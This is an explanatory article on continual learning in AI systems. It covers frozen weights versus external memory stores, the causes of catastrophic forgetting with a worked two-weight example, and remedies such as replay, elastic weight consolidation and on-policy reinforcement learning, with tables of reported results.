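# Continual Learning and the Accumulation of Skill in AI Systems

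## What it means for a deployed AI system to keep learning

Continual learning is the ability of an AI system to keep learning from experience, including after its release, without losing what it already knows. People do this routinely, but most AI systems in public use do it weakly. They are roughly like a new colleague who does brilliant work every day but forgets overnight the client's name, the layout of the files, and any mistake that was explained the day before. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the field's history and prospects, gives the example of someone who has written a paper with a language model's help and must give the model that paper again before starting work on a follow-up.

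### Weights, context and external stores

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, start out random. During training, a program runs huge amounts of text through the network, compares each prediction of the next word with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Developers then train the network further on narrower material, including people's ratings of its answers, to make it helpful and safe. Then they stop training, test the model and release it.

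Once deployed, the model is frozen, meaning its weights do not change while people use it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights. Freezing is partly a protection. If every piece of feedback changed the model, hostile users could easily make it racist, and even well-meaning ones would probably make it forget much of its original training.

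A frozen model can still use new information that appears in its context, the text available to it while it produces an answer. The context usually holds the conversation so far, any attached documents and the developer's instructions. If a client's name appears there, the model can use it for the rest of the conversation but not in the next one. To carry the name over, developers add an external store of files, notes, skills or databases outside the weights, which the system writes to and reads in later sessions. When a chatbot seems to remember someone from last week, software has saved some text and put it back into the context. Transformer compares this to the way Leonard, who cannot form new memories in the film *Memento*, tattoos clues on his own body.

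### The definition and its conditions

An AI system learns continually when its experience during use changes it in ways that last and that alter what it does later. Whether a system does this is close to a yes-or-no question, but how well it does so is a matter of degree and depends on three conditions. First, the system must keep changing in this way, so that a good part of its experience has a lasting effect. Second, it must gain useful knowledge and abilities from these changes efficiently, learning from a handful of examples when a person could do the same. Third, it must avoid catastrophic forgetting, the severe loss of earlier abilities that training on something new can cause.

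Retention, the ability to do later what one learned earlier, need not be perfect. People who passed calculus twelve years ago may well fail a test today, but they are still learners. A system can lose either what it just learned or an older skill. A chatbot that starts a new conversation with an empty context has returned to its state at release, so it has lost what it learned in the previous conversation. A network that gets worse at French after training on chemistry has kept what it learned about chemistry but lost some of its earlier skill.

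Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, a test of AI agents on professional work, put the general idea into one line. (An agent is a language model that can act over many steps, for instance by running commands or using software.)

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights and s is whatever the system retains outside them. The experience available at update n is e, which consists of records of actions and their results, along with any feedback. U is the procedure that turns the old state and the new experience into the next state. If the model is frozen, θₙ₊₁ equals θₙ and all the learning has to happen in s. The formula holds even when an agent saves a wrong lesson, so the definition also needs the conditions about useful gains and old abilities.

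Some writers use the term more narrowly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* reserves it for changes to the weights. An article in Lawfare uses a similar definition and concludes that frontier models cannot yet learn in this way. There is a good reason for the narrow usage, since a developer can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. Both are still ways of learning, however. If an agent writes a note after failing on Monday and the note makes it succeed on Tuesday, the system has learned, and it now behaves differently from the system that was tested on Monday morning. The broad definition includes such cases and treats the location of the change as a separate question.

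### Three levels

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of learning in deployed systems. Its baseline is a fully frozen system that treats every query independently, so the same input has the same range of possible outputs regardless of who asks or when. The first level is in-context learning, in which information builds up over the turns of a session and disappears when the session ends, as in an ordinary chat. In storage-based learning, the weights also stay fixed, but the system can write to an external store and read from it in later sessions. Chatbots' memory features and agents' skill files work this way. Parameter-based learning changes the weights after release in response to experience. A single system can combine all three. The first two are already widely used, while changing weights after release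 is mostly a research topic.

*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives an example of storage-based learning. Its coding agent repairs programs, and some of the bugs concern boundary conditions, such as a loop that runs one step too far. The agent uses feedback on its repairs to revise a skill written in ordinary language, saves the skill, and retrieves it when it next meets a bug of that family. The weights never change, but the agent must still preserve its old abilities, because a rule learned from boundary bugs can end up in the prompts for ordering problems, where it may do harm. The study therefore measures both the gain on the current family of tasks and the change on the others.

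Some designs do not fit neatly into one level. Google's Titans architecture runs a small memory network beside a larger core model. The small network updates its weights in response to surprising inputs, while the core stays frozen. This looks parameter-based by Pacchiardi and colleagues' criterion, since some of the system's parameters change. Zhao and colleagues would put the same memory in s, because their θ covers only the core model. Either label is defensible as long as the reader knows which weights change.

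### What continual learning is not

Periodic retraining is the practice closest to continual learning. A developer collects new data, trains a new version, and releases it in place of the old one. The developer may retrain from scratch on all the data or continue from the existing weights with older material mixed in, but the deployed system learns nothing between releases. More frequent releases don't by themselves amount to continual learning. In June 2026 Volcengine, the cloud business of the Chinese company ByteDance, launched a coding and agent model named Doubao-Seed-Evolving and promised two to four updates a month, as 心月 (2026) reported in *Seedance 2.5将于7月上线,服务具身智能、工业制造等产业场景*. This may be continual learning if the updates draw on the deployed model's own experience, but it is only a fast release cycle if they contain nothing except new work by the developer.

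One-off fine-tuning is extra training of a finished model for a purpose such as legal drafting. The change lasts, but the training happens once, on data that somebody chose, and then the weights are frozen again. Low-rank adaptation, a popular version that takes less compute, leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, which Transformer likens to sticking a note with your own changes into a cookbook. Repeating the process on data from the model's use would make fine-tuning a form of continual learning.

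Looking up documents is easier to confuse with learning, because both can involve a database. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds passages relevant to a question and places them in the model's context. A model that consults a company handbook this way learns nothing from its work, because the work doesn't change the handbook. Pacchiardi and colleagues list retrieval as an example of storage-based learning, which is right only if the system can also write to the store. If an agent saves the cases it has solved and retrieves them later, its experience changes what it does.

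Online learning comes from an older branch of theory. A learner repeatedly predicts, gets feedback and updates, usually with the aim of keeping its total error low. A spam filter that adapts to this month's tricks and forgets last year's can be an excellent online learner, but continual learning also requires that useful old knowledge survive. Lawfare uses "test-time training" as another name for continual learning, but Zhao and colleagues define it as a mechanism in which the system builds a training objective from the inputs it meets in use and adjusts its weights or an adaptive memory accordingly. A system that discards these adjustments after each answer does not accumulate learning.

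Recursive self-improvement concerns U, the updating procedure in the formula above. An agent that learns a client's accounting rules adds to s and will do the accounts better. If the agent then finds that it has been saving the wrong sort of lesson and rewrites its rule for what to save, it changes U, and with it how the agent will learn from then on. Such a change is recursive when it makes the agent better at improving itself further. Continual learning doesn't require this and can go on for years with the same U.

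### Hard cases

An agent might fail at a task because a test suite needs a particular setting, write the setting in a notes file, and read the file at the start of every later session. The model itself has not learned anything, since a copy of it on another machine would lack the lesson without the file. But the system made up of the model and its file has learned, and that system is what the user works with. Stored notes count as learning only if they change what the agent does. As Zhao and colleagues observe, persistent state lets work continue across sessions without showing that the agent has become more capable.

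The case is slightly more complicated when a person helps write the lesson. If a person reads the agent's failed attempts and types the lesson into the file, the system has changed permanently, but the person did the learning and will have to do it again next time. If the person says "write that down" and the agent works out what to write, both contribute to the learning. Both cases meet the definition, but the first does worse on the efficiency condition because human attention is slow and scarce.

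Long conversations are a borderline case, a weak form of continual learning that gets stronger as they lengthen. Within one, the model may pick up a user's habits, correct its own errors and apply what it was told hours earlier. All this is lost when the session closes, so it fails the test of lasting change. But sessions can now run long, and because contexts have limits, many systems have the model summarize the work so far as the context fills and continue from the summary. *When Memories Get Good* argues that this does the same job as a written memory, since in both cases a model passes compressed information to a later instance of itself. That is correct, and it makes the end of a session a poor place to draw a sharp line. How long a change must last depends on the work. A lesson that vanishes after a ten-minute chat does little for the next chat, but one that survives a three-month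 project has lasted long enough for that project, even if somebody then deletes the conversation.

Suppose a developer replaces its model every three months with a successor trained partly on users' conversations. Each model is frozen while it is deployed. A user who corrects the model in January sees the same mistake in February, and whether the correction affects the April model depends on what the developer selected for training. The deployed system does not learn continually, because the updates are too infrequent to help with the work that prompted them. The company could still fairly describe its product as learning from users, since experience shapes the series of models as a whole.

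Whether a deployed system keeps learning depends partly on the interval between updates. Cursor has shortened that interval for Composer, its coding model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that collects billions of tokens (fragments of text about the size of a short word) from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into reward signals and uses those signals to adjust all the model's weights. The company then tests the new version and releases it if it finds no significant regression. The whole cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison between versions, the rate at which the model's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

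Each released version of Composer is frozen while it serves users, but the service still learns continually through its weights, because its own recent experience makes lasting changes to them several times a day. It learns inefficiently, however. Jackson and colleagues report that the signal is noisy and needs large batches before progress shows, so one user's patient explanation has almost no effect, and thousands of people would need to give the same explanation for the system to learn it. Composer differs from a successor released each quarter because its experience updates it while it is still doing the work that produced that experience, whatever the exact number of hours between updates.

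### From 1989 to present agents

Research on continual learning began in 1989, when Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that a neural network trained on one task after another could overwrite what it had learned before, because each task updated the same weights. The result bothered psychologists as well as engineers, since people learn things in sequence and a model of the mind should be able to do the same. Engineers mostly worked around the problem by shuffling their training data so that the tasks were mixed together.

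In the 1990s, researchers added a more ambitious goal, which Zhao and colleagues describe as accumulation, where earlier learning makes later learning easier. Mark Ring's 1994 doctoral thesis had "continual learning" in its title, and in 1995 Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell wrote about lifelong learning for robots. When deep networks became dominant, researchers turned back to preventing the loss of earlier learning. In 2016 and 2017, they tried protecting important weights, replaying old examples, adding new parts to a network, and training it to keep reproducing its earlier outputs.

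Large language models offered another way to keep learning. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its context, with no change to its weights. From 2023, researchers built agents that saved written lessons from their failures, or libraries of skills they had worked out, and added these to later contexts. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that scale and broad initial training had meanwhile made interference much milder, and that the older field had concentrated on what turned out to be the wrong problems. On this view, the bigger gap between people and present models is in cumulative learning, in which each new skill builds on earlier ones and helps with later ones.

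As of late 2026, the best-known public models still have frozen weights and retain experience mostly as text. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published on 27 October, describes deployed language models as "largely static", with a fixed knowledge cutoff. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) similarly finds that what deployed agents acquire in one interaction does not naturally improve the next. Zhao and colleagues tested seventeen configurations, including models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and in all of them kept the weights frozen and let the agents retain only what was stored outside the weights. In products such as Claude Cowork and Codex, developers set the rules for memory and skills in advance, and the agent has begun to choose what to keep within those rules.

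## How new training overwrites old skills

Changing a model's weights to teach it something new can damage what it already did well, so a service like Cursor's, which produces new weights several times a day, has to test each version for regressions. The damage happens because a network keeps many skills in the same weights and ordinary training responds only to errors on the current data. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* explains that training on a new task changes the shared weights to reduce errors on that task, but nothing in the procedure prevents errors on old tasks from increasing.

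### An example with two weights

A model with only two weights is enough to show this. It takes two inputs, x1 and x2, and predicts

w1·x1 + w2·x2

Task A has input (1,1) and target 2, and task B has input (1,0) and target 0. Suppose earlier training on A left the weights at (1,1). The model then predicts 1 + 1 = 2 for A, which is right, and 1 for B, which is too high.

The model is then trained on B alone. Gradient descent, the standard method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. B's second input is 0, so w2 has no effect on the prediction and stays at 1. Only w1 changes, dropping to 0. With weights (0,1), the model gets B right, but its prediction for A has fallen from 2 to 1.

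This loss was avoidable, since the weights (0,2) solve both tasks. Training would have had to raise w2 while lowering w1 to reach them, but only A's data provide a reason to raise w2, and training on B didn't include A's data.

How much damage B does depends on how far the tasks overlap. One small training step on B changes the prediction for A by

−η · e · (x_A · x_B)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and e is the current error on B. The last term is the overlap of the two inputs: multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. Here it is 1·1 + 1·0 = 1. If B's input were (1,−1), the overlap would be 0 and training on B could never disturb A. Roughly the same rule holds for small steps in a deep network, with the gradients of the two tasks in place of their inputs.

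Alternating between the tasks gradually repairs the damage. At (0,1) the prediction for A is too low by 1, and because both of A's inputs are 1, training on A raises both weights equally, to (0.5,1.5). Training on B again returns w1 to 0, which gives (0,1.5) and an error of 0.5 on A. The next cycle passes through (0.25,1.75) and ends at (0,1.75), with an error of 0.25. Each cycle halves A's error, and the weights approach (0,2). Shuffling the training data, the engineers' old workaround, amounts to alternating very fast.

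### Replaying old data

Replay restores some of the missing data by mixing old examples into the new training. In the example, minimizing the errors on A and B together leads to (0,2), the only weights with no error on either task. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* reports that a very simple replay method, which just kept a buffer of old examples, outperformed many sophisticated methods on the field's standard benchmarks. It also describes the approach that has become usual for updating a language model on new text, which is to raise the learning rate again, lower it again, and replay a small fraction of the old text. In models of up to 10 billion weights, this worked as well as retraining on all the old and new data together.

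Mixing a small fraction of old data into new training does not always fully protect old skills. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified model whose outputs are a mixture of old and new behaviour. If old samples make up a fraction λ of the training data, ordinary training on example answers brings the old behaviour's share of the outputs to exactly λ. Without old samples, that share goes to zero.

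The bigger practical problem is getting the old data, which may be private, enormous or unavailable outside the original developer. Language models can help get around this by generating text that resembles their training data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, first tried this on a tiny model that learned four tasks on digits in sequence: addition, reversing, sorting, and addition modulo 1000. With standard training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as the model learned each new one. When a frozen copy of the model generated examples of the earlier tasks for replay, the forgetting disappeared.

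They then taught Llama 3.2 1B, a small chat model from Meta, to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. To get replay text they gave the model only the marker that opens a document, and it wrote things like scientific abstracts and program code. During training they penalized changes in the model's predictions on this text. They measured the changes by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution q is from another, p:

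KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log(p(y)/q(y))

The penalty is zero when the two agree, and it almost eliminated the drop in scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. Ordinary training on another model's pretraining data, as a substitute for Llama's own, caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model then had a second unfamiliar kind of text to learn.

Replay also saves computing time. Low learning rates reduce forgetting but need many more training steps. Marek and colleagues found that with replay they could use a high rate without the usual forgetting.

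### Protecting important weights

If nobody has the old data, a summary of which weights mattered may do instead. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed this in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) under the name of elastic weight consolidation, after the way brains make some synapses less changeable once they are vital to a skill. The method trains on B while pulling each weight back towards its old value, and it pulls harder on the weights that A depends on. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) gives the quantity to minimize, which in slightly simplified notation is

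L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − aᵢ)²

L_B is the ordinary error on task B, θᵢ is the i-th weight, aᵢ is that weight's value after training on A, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the weight's importance to A. It comes from the Fisher information, which is the average squared effect of a small change in the weight on the log-probability the model gives to its outputs for A.

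In the example, both of A's inputs are 1, so both weights get an importance of 1. Take half the squared error as L_B and set λ to 1. The quantity to minimize is then

½·w1² + ½·(w1 − 1)² + ½·(w2 − 1)²

The last term holds w2 at 1. The first term pulls w1 towards 0 and the second pulls it equally hard towards 1, so w1 settles at 0.5. The resulting weights, (0.5, 1), predict 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, missing each target by 0.5. Changing λ doesn't help, because the two errors always add up to 1 and a stronger penalty only moves error from A to B.

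The penalty fails here because it judges each weight separately. A doesn't need w1 to stay at 1 or w2 to stay at 1. It needs their sum to stay at 2. The full Fisher matrix contains this information, since besides an entry for each weight it has entries for each pair. Here all four entries are 1, and the penalty becomes

½·((w1 − 1) + (w2 − 1))²

This is zero whenever the weights add up to 2. Training on B can now lower w1 to 0 without increasing it, as long as w2 rises to 2. The minimum is at (0,2), where neither task has any error.

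The full matrix is too large for anyone to use on a large network. *Continual Learning* (2020) points out that its number of entries is the square of the number of weights, while the diagonal, which drops the pairs, needs only one value per weight. For a model with a billion weights, small by present standards, the full matrix has a billion billion entries and the diagonal has a billion. Even the full matrix is exact only in a simple case like this one. In a deep network, it describes how A's outputs respond to small changes around the old weights, and it becomes less accurate as training moves the weights further from those values.

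### Separate adapters and sparse updates

Another approach is to freeze the old weights and store the new learning in an adapter, a small set of additional weights such as those trained in low-rank adaptation. In the example, we could freeze (1,1) and train an adapter of (−1,0) for B. The combined weights are then (0,1), which give the right prediction for B, and turning the adapter off restores the right prediction for A. But the system needs a way to identify the current task. If the adapter stays on for A, the prediction is 1 again, and freezing the original weights hasn't helped.

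*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning for language models, rates separate modules as strong on isolation, with potentially near-zero forgetting, but with storage that grows with each task and weaker transfer between tasks. An adapter that is always on lacks this protection. When Marek and colleagues trained a 205-million-weight model on mathematical text, the model learned less of the mathematics and forgot more of the general text with low-rank adaptation than with ordinary fine-tuning.

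Sparse updates change only a few of a model's existing weights, which helps only if old skills don't depend on those weights. In the example, training on B was already sparse because it changed only one of the two weights, but A needed that weight.

Memory layers, which are large tables of slots built into a network, make it easier to choose what to update because any one input uses only a few slots. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) ranks the slots by relevance to the new material, using a formula from search engines that favours what is frequent in one document and rare elsewhere, and updates only the top ones. On factual questions, this gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than either ordinary fine-tuning or low-rank adaptation. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to pretrained models. The models learned trivia quickly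 with minimal forgetting, whereas ordinary fine-tuning taught them little of it and severely damaged their school mathematics. The method probably suits isolated facts best, because a fact can be stored in a few slots that little else uses. It is less clear where to store a new way of reasoning, which has to work with much of what the model already does.

### Learning from the model's own outputs

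The remedies described so far all add something to training. In 2025 several groups reported that, even without such additions, models forget much less with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers written by people or by another model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call training data on-policy when the current version of the model produced it.

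Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights on one new task at a time. They used correct answers from a much larger Llama model for supervised fine-tuning, and GRPO, a popular method that compares several of the model's answers to the same question, for reinforcement learning. They measured the gain on the new task and the average drop on the other tasks, which included mathematics and two safety tests. The table gives both in percentage points, and a negative drop is a slight improvement.

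| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
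| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The researchers removed parts of reinforcement learning one at a time to find out which one limited forgetting. Dropping the penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference in most cases, and a simpler algorithm without GRPO's comparison of answers caused about as little forgetting. The deciding factor was the source of the answers. Supervised fine-tuning on answers that the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting, but most of it went away when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Generating data once per pass takes much less compute than doing it at every step.

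In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found the same pattern with Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. Because the result of a single run might depend on its settings, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs each could reach. They suggest that the pattern arises because many tasks have several correct answers, and on-policy training tends to settle on the ones the model was already likely to give. Suppose a model is asked to name an even digit, and at first it answers 4 with probability 0.6, 2 with probability 0.2 and an odd digit the rest of the time. If training keeps only the model's own correct answers, the probabilities become 0.75 for 4 and 0.25 for 2. Of all the distributions that always give a correct answer, this is the closest to the original in KL divergence. Supervised training on examples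 that all said 8 would also teach the model to answer correctly, but would move it much further from the original distribution.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that could recognize both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further only to tell even digits from odd ones. The KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the digits, accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. In the language models the figure was 71 per cent. Changes in the weights accounted for only 58 per cent in the small network, even when weighted by the Fisher information, as in elastic weight consolidation. The researchers also worked out which supervised labels would teach the digit task with the smallest KL divergence, and training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

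*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces most of the forgetting caused by supervised examples to words where the model is confident of one word and the example has another. A model's own answers contain hardly any such conflicts, and leaving the conflicting words out of training nearly eliminated the forgetting. According to *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026), a theoretical study of a very simple classifier, even entirely correct examples can do harm, because the model also learns their style, and fitting that style can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks.

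The two-weight example shows a problem with the KL explanation. The weights (0,1) and (0,2) give the same prediction for B, so any measure taken on B alone is the same for both, yet one forgets A and the other doesn't. A change measured on the new task may predict forgetting well across ordinary training runs, but it can't be the whole cause. Chen and colleagues found settings where the relationship failed. In a small experiment, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared two runs that had drifted almost equally far from the original model, 0.01093 and 0.01092 on its measure. One retained 83 per cent of its earlier performance and the other 95 per cent.

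Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that what counts is the change in behaviour on the old tasks, and prove a bound to go with it:

loss on an old task ≤ R · √(H·D/2)

R is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task's inputs. They also doubted the earlier evidence, because much of it came from a single new task or from test material old enough to have appeared in the model's pretraining data. So they trained Qwen3-VL-4B, an image-and-text model, on five recent tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They measured its accuracy on each task just after training on that task, then compared the average of those scores with its average accuracy after all five.

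| Training method | Just after each task (%) | At the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 |
| GSPO, a newer relative of GRPO | 70.1 | 55.9 |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 69.7 | 67.3 |

Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning here too, but it still led to losses of 11 to 14 points over only five tasks. With GRPO, the model's navigation score ended at 15.3 per cent, below the 20.8 per cent it had before any of this training. The method in the last row adds a penalty derived from elastic weight consolidation. It uses how far each weight moved during earlier tasks as an easily computed proxy for its importance, and penalizes further changes to the weights that moved most. Protecting the same number of weights at random gave a final average of 56.2, hardly better than GSPO with no protection. The form of the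 penalty mattered about as much as the choice of weights. The method penalizes the absolute size of each change, which keeps most protected weights close to where they were. A squared penalty on the same weights reached only 57.4, because it penalizes small changes very little, and many of these can add up.

Reinforcement learning can cause a model to lose skills even in the subject it is training on. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked individual mathematics and coding problems while models with 3 to 8 billion weights trained on those subjects, and found that the models lost some of their gains during the run and did not recover them. Replay reduced these losses.

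The learning rate may also explain more of the difference in forgetting than on-policy data does. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) studied distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities. At equal learning rates, students forgot slightly less in nearly every comparison when they trained on text they had not written themselves. Lowering the rate mattered far more, and in one version of the method it removed most of the forgetting without hurting performance on the new task. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower rate for supervised fine-tuning, but it reduced performance on the new task. Distillation may tolerate a lower rate better because it gives the student the teacher's whole distribution over possible next words, while a supervised example gives only one word. So there is good evidence that reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting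 than supervised fine-tuning as commonly practised, but the reason is still disputed.

### Knowledge that is erased and knowledge that is out of reach

A model that fails an old test may have lost the knowledge, or may still have it but no longer use it. In the two-weight model, w2 still has its old value of 1 after training on B, so relearning A starts from an error of 1, while an untrained model with weights (0,0) would start from an error of 2. People also relearn a forgotten list faster than they first learned it, an effect psychologists call savings. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites work from the 1980s and 1990s that found savings in small neural networks and, in some cases, found that training on unrelated associations brought forgotten ones back.

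In language models, quick relearning is often a sign that the knowledge was never lost. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that many drops in performance reflect a loss of "task alignment", the link between what a model knows and the kind of answer a task calls for. The first steps of training on a new task can break this link, and brief training on a few old examples can restore it. Freezing the model's bottom layers also helped considerably in four continual learning settings.

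Researchers can also look inside the network with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal representations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. If the probe can still tell old categories apart when the network's own output no longer can, the representations still contain the information. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) used probes on image classifiers to separate "deep" forgetting, in the representations, from "shallow" forgetting, in the final layer that turns them into an answer. Replaying a small store of old images prevented most deep forgetting, but shallow forgetting disappeared completely only when the network replayed nearly all the old data. This is because many different boundaries can perfectly separate a few stored images, and most of those boundaries are in the wrong place for the images that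 weren't stored. Networks that started from broad pretraining showed almost no deep forgetting.

Palit and colleagues trained a small language model on facts about two groups of fictitious people, such as their home towns and employers, with a different pool of possible answers for each group. Then they trained it only on new people whose answers came from the second pool. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered even though the model never saw those people again, and then slowly and permanently declined. The collapse happened because all these facts share some structure. "The home town of" one person looks much like "the home town of" another, so learning the new facts moved every old representation in the same direction, towards the second pool of answers. The representations of the first group's facts were still distinct from one another, but they no longer led to the right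 answers. Once the model had learned the new facts individually, the common shift interfered with those too, so further training partly reversed it and recall of the first group improved. The slow decline came from smaller changes, different for each fact, that kept accumulating. When the researchers subtracted the common shift from the model's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

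Palit and colleagues then repeated the experiment with OLMo 2 1B, an open language model that could already recall many real facts. When it learned arbitrary facts about invented people, its recall of the old facts fell and then recovered. When the new facts concerned real products and their makers, recall fell and didn't recover, probably because a product's type helps predict its maker, so the shift stayed useful and training didn't undo it. Even then, most of the old facts were still in the model. Removing a single direction from the change in each weight matrix restored recall of them, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. They tested only this one pretrained model, and the two sets of new facts differed in other ways as well. But the result suggests a trade-off, in which the shared structure that helps a model generalize to new facts also blocks its recall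 of old ones.

Whether knowledge is hidden or erased makes no immediate difference to a user, who gets no answer either way, but it affects how the knowledge can be restored. A different prompt, a few old examples or a small edit to the weights may be enough to recover hidden knowledge, but the model has to relearn erased knowledge, which requires that someone still has the data.

### Larger models and broader pretraining

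Most of the classic results on forgetting come from small networks, sometimes only a few layers deep, that researchers trained from scratch on a long series of tasks. This is one reason the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen, in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, thinks the older field worked on the wrong problem. In wider networks, learning one task interferes less with others, partly because the gradients of different tasks overlap less. This overlap also determined the damage in the two-weight example. Models with broad pretraining also forget less than models that start from random weights, and this advantage grows with model size.

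Lampinen's main evidence is that developers train language models in several very different stages. This would not work if each stage erased what the previous ones taught, or if the network lost its plasticity (its capacity to learn new things) along the way. Lampinen does not think the problem has disappeared entirely.

The measurements above support part of this. Pretrained networks do keep most of their internal representations, and much of what they seem to forget is recoverable. But models of 4 to 8 billion weights still lost tens of points under plain supervised fine-tuning, enough for a user to notice. The success of multi-stage training is also limited evidence about learning after release, because developers choose the order of the stages, smooth the transitions, tune the learning rates and can mix in old data when performance drops. They have much less control over what data comes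 next when a deployed system learns from whatever its users bring.

Larger models forget less partly because they have spare capacity. The two-weight model has just enough capacity for A and B. If we add a task C, with input (0,1) and target 0, no weights can solve all three, so even perfect replay could only spread the error around. Marek and colleagues show the same limit in language models, which can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of information per weight. They trained two models of the same small size on English and then taught them Spanish, with a penalty for changing their old predictions. A model that had seen 20 tokens of text per weight learned Spanish without getting worse at English. One that had seen 17,000 tokens per weight was nearly full, and it got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish. Among models that were equally good after pretraining, the larger ones forgot less.

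Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 50 million weights, and neither Marek and colleagues nor Shenfeld and colleagues tested anything near the size of the leading models. If the result also holds for deployed models, it will affect some more than others. To keep running costs down, developers often train small models for far longer than their size would suggest, in some cases on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight. These models are cheap enough to update often, but they may have the least capacity left to learn anything new.

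## How old skills help or hinder new ones

A model can keep all its skills and still learn each new one as slowly as if it had none. Transfer is the effect of learning one task on performance at another. It is forward when an earlier task affects a later one and backward when a later task affects an earlier one, so catastrophic forgetting is severe negative backward transfer.

### The accuracy matrix

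Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed a simple way to measure both. A researcher trains a system on several tasks in sequence and, after each one, tests it on all of them. The results form a matrix in which R(i,j) is the accuracy on task j just after training on task i. If there are T tasks and b(i) is the untrained system's accuracy on task i, then

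backward transfer = 1/(T−1) · Σ [R(T,i) − R(i,i)], for i from 1 to T−1

forward transfer = 1/(T−1) · Σ [R(i−1,i) − b(i)], for i from 2 to T

Backward transfer compares the final score on each old task with the score just after training on it. Forward transfer compares the score on each new task just before training on it with an untrained system's score on the same task.

Suppose the tasks are vocabulary quizzes in French, Spanish and Italian, with ten options per question, so guessing scores 10 per cent. One developer trains a separate network for each language, and another trains one network on all three in turn. The table gives illustrative scores in per cent.

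| Trained so far | Separate: French | Separate: Spanish | Separate: Italian | Shared: French | Shared: Spanish | Shared: Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| French | 80 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| French, Spanish | 80 | 80 | 10 | 70 | 85 | 50 |
| All three | 80 | 80 | 80 | 65 | 75 | 90 |

The separate networks have a backward transfer of 0, because French and Spanish both stay at 80. Their forward transfer is also 0, because training on French leaves accuracy on Spanish at chance. The shared network has a backward transfer of (−15 − 10)/2 = −12.5 points and a forward transfer of (30 + 40)/2 = 35 points. The separate networks have the better final average, 80 against 76.7, so a benchmark that reported only that number would rank them first. But the shared network would probably be better for someone about to add Portuguese.

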